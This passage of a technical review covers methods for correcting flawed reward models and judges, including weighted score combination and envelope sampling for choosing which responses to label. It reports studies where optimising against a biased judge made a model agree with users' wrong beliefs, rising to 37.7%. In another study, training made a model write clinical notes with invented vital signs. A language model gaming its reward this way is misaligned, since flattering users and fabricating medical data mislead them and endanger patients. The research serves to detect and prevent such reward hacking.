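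In the language experiment, the "true" reward was the probability a larger language model assigned to the text. The proxies were two language-model scores, a grammar score and a measure of word variety. MARTINI used either 256 labelled texts or 256 rankings. At a low steering strength, its outputs were closer to the target distribution than those of the other practical methods. At higher strengths, the distribution of true rewards kept getting closer to its target, but the texts themselves were eventually further from the target distribution than unsteered text.

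MARTINI was also more accurate on images. With 32 labelled images per task, its average reward differed from the target by 1.27, compared with 1.98 for the best competing method and 7.51 without steering. This comparison used seven of 19 tasks, chosen for their reliable reference estimates. When MARTINI steered a model of how small molecules bind to proteins, the share of predictions that were both accurate and physically valid rose from 61.8% to 64.5%, but the share that were physically valid, whether accurate or not, fell from 98.3% to 91.8%.

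Wang and colleagues' method, SLOP, combines several models' scores, setting their weights by directly maximising true reward on labelled examples. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The scores were the log-probabilities that four language models gave each response, and they set the weights using 200 labelled problems. The table gives percent accuracy on other problems, averaged over batch sizes from 20 to 200. Best-of-n used either the best of the four models' scores or their unweighted sum.

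| Model that wrote the responses | One response | Best-of-n | SLOP, random choice | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Fitting the weights adds one to three points over best-of-n for the three weaker models and nothing for Phi-3.5-mini. This gain takes a lot of compute because all four models have to score every candidate. A single response from Phi-3.5-mini was more accurate than any combination that started from a weaker model's responses. For the two weakest models, the fitted combination depends mostly on Phi-3.5-mini's score, so much of the benefit may come from having a better model judge the answers.

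Adding more models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In a simplified Gaussian model with equally good scores, Wang and colleagues find that m scores with correlation η are equivalent to m/(1 + η(m − 1)) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten scores are equivalent to 1.8 independent scores, and the equivalent number stays below two however many are added.

### Choosing which responses to label

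All these remedies need true labels, and labels on ordinary base-model responses rarely reveal rare flaws. Dandapanthula and colleagues study which responses to label before correcting a reward. Let r now be the corrected reward and ρ the distribution from which the labelled responses come. Applying the formula for the divergence between tilts, they bound the loss from using r instead of v by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(p_r\,\|\,p_v)\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{2}\;C\;\mathrm{Var}_\rho(r-v)$$

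The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under any tilt between p_r and p_v to its probability under ρ. If the labelled responses are sampled from the base model and the corrected reward still overrates response D, C is about a million at β = 1, so a small average error on the labelled responses does not guarantee a small error under the tilts.

The true reward is unknown, so Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that both it and the corrected reward are within a certain distance of the current judge's score. For each response, they find the highest probability it has under any tilt by a reward in that range, then normalise these probabilities so they sum to one. The resulting *envelope* distribution gives the smallest possible worst-case coverage factor.

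To sample from the envelope, they first optimise the base model against the uncorrected judge. They then draw responses from the resulting model and accept less likely responses with higher probability. If the judge's errors span a range of at most S, the acceptance rate can be as low as e^(−βS), which is one in 148 when βS = 5.

In a simplified model, K bad responses share a small base probability ε, and the judge overrates all of them. Finding and correcting them takes on the order of K log K labels on responses drawn from the envelope, and about 1/ε times as many on responses drawn from the base model. No other way of choosing responses to label needs substantially fewer labels than the envelope.

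In a sycophancy test, Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after the user stated a wrong belief. It could give only the correct answer or the user's, so the researchers could compute every tilt exactly. The base model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Tilting at β = 4 by a judge that favoured agreement raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on base-model answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels on envelope answers cut it to 2.1%.

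In a more realistic test, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored them for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. The researchers labelled eight notes, had a language model rewrite the judge's instructions using these labelled notes, and trained Qwen3-4B with the revised judge.

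| | Untrained model | Labels on base-model notes | Labels on envelope notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

Envelope labels prevented most of the harm, but they hardly improved quality over the untrained model. GPT-5.6 Terra, another language model, scored the quality because physicians couldn't review thousands of notes. The training only approximated a tilt, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

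Envelope sampling requires an extra optimisation run, access to the model's probabilities and a guess at how wrong the judge might be. A simpler option is to label the outputs of the model optimised against the uncorrected judge, without reweighting them. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that reweighting was necessary when the judge overrated several kinds of bad output to different degrees, because the most overrated kind crowds out the others.
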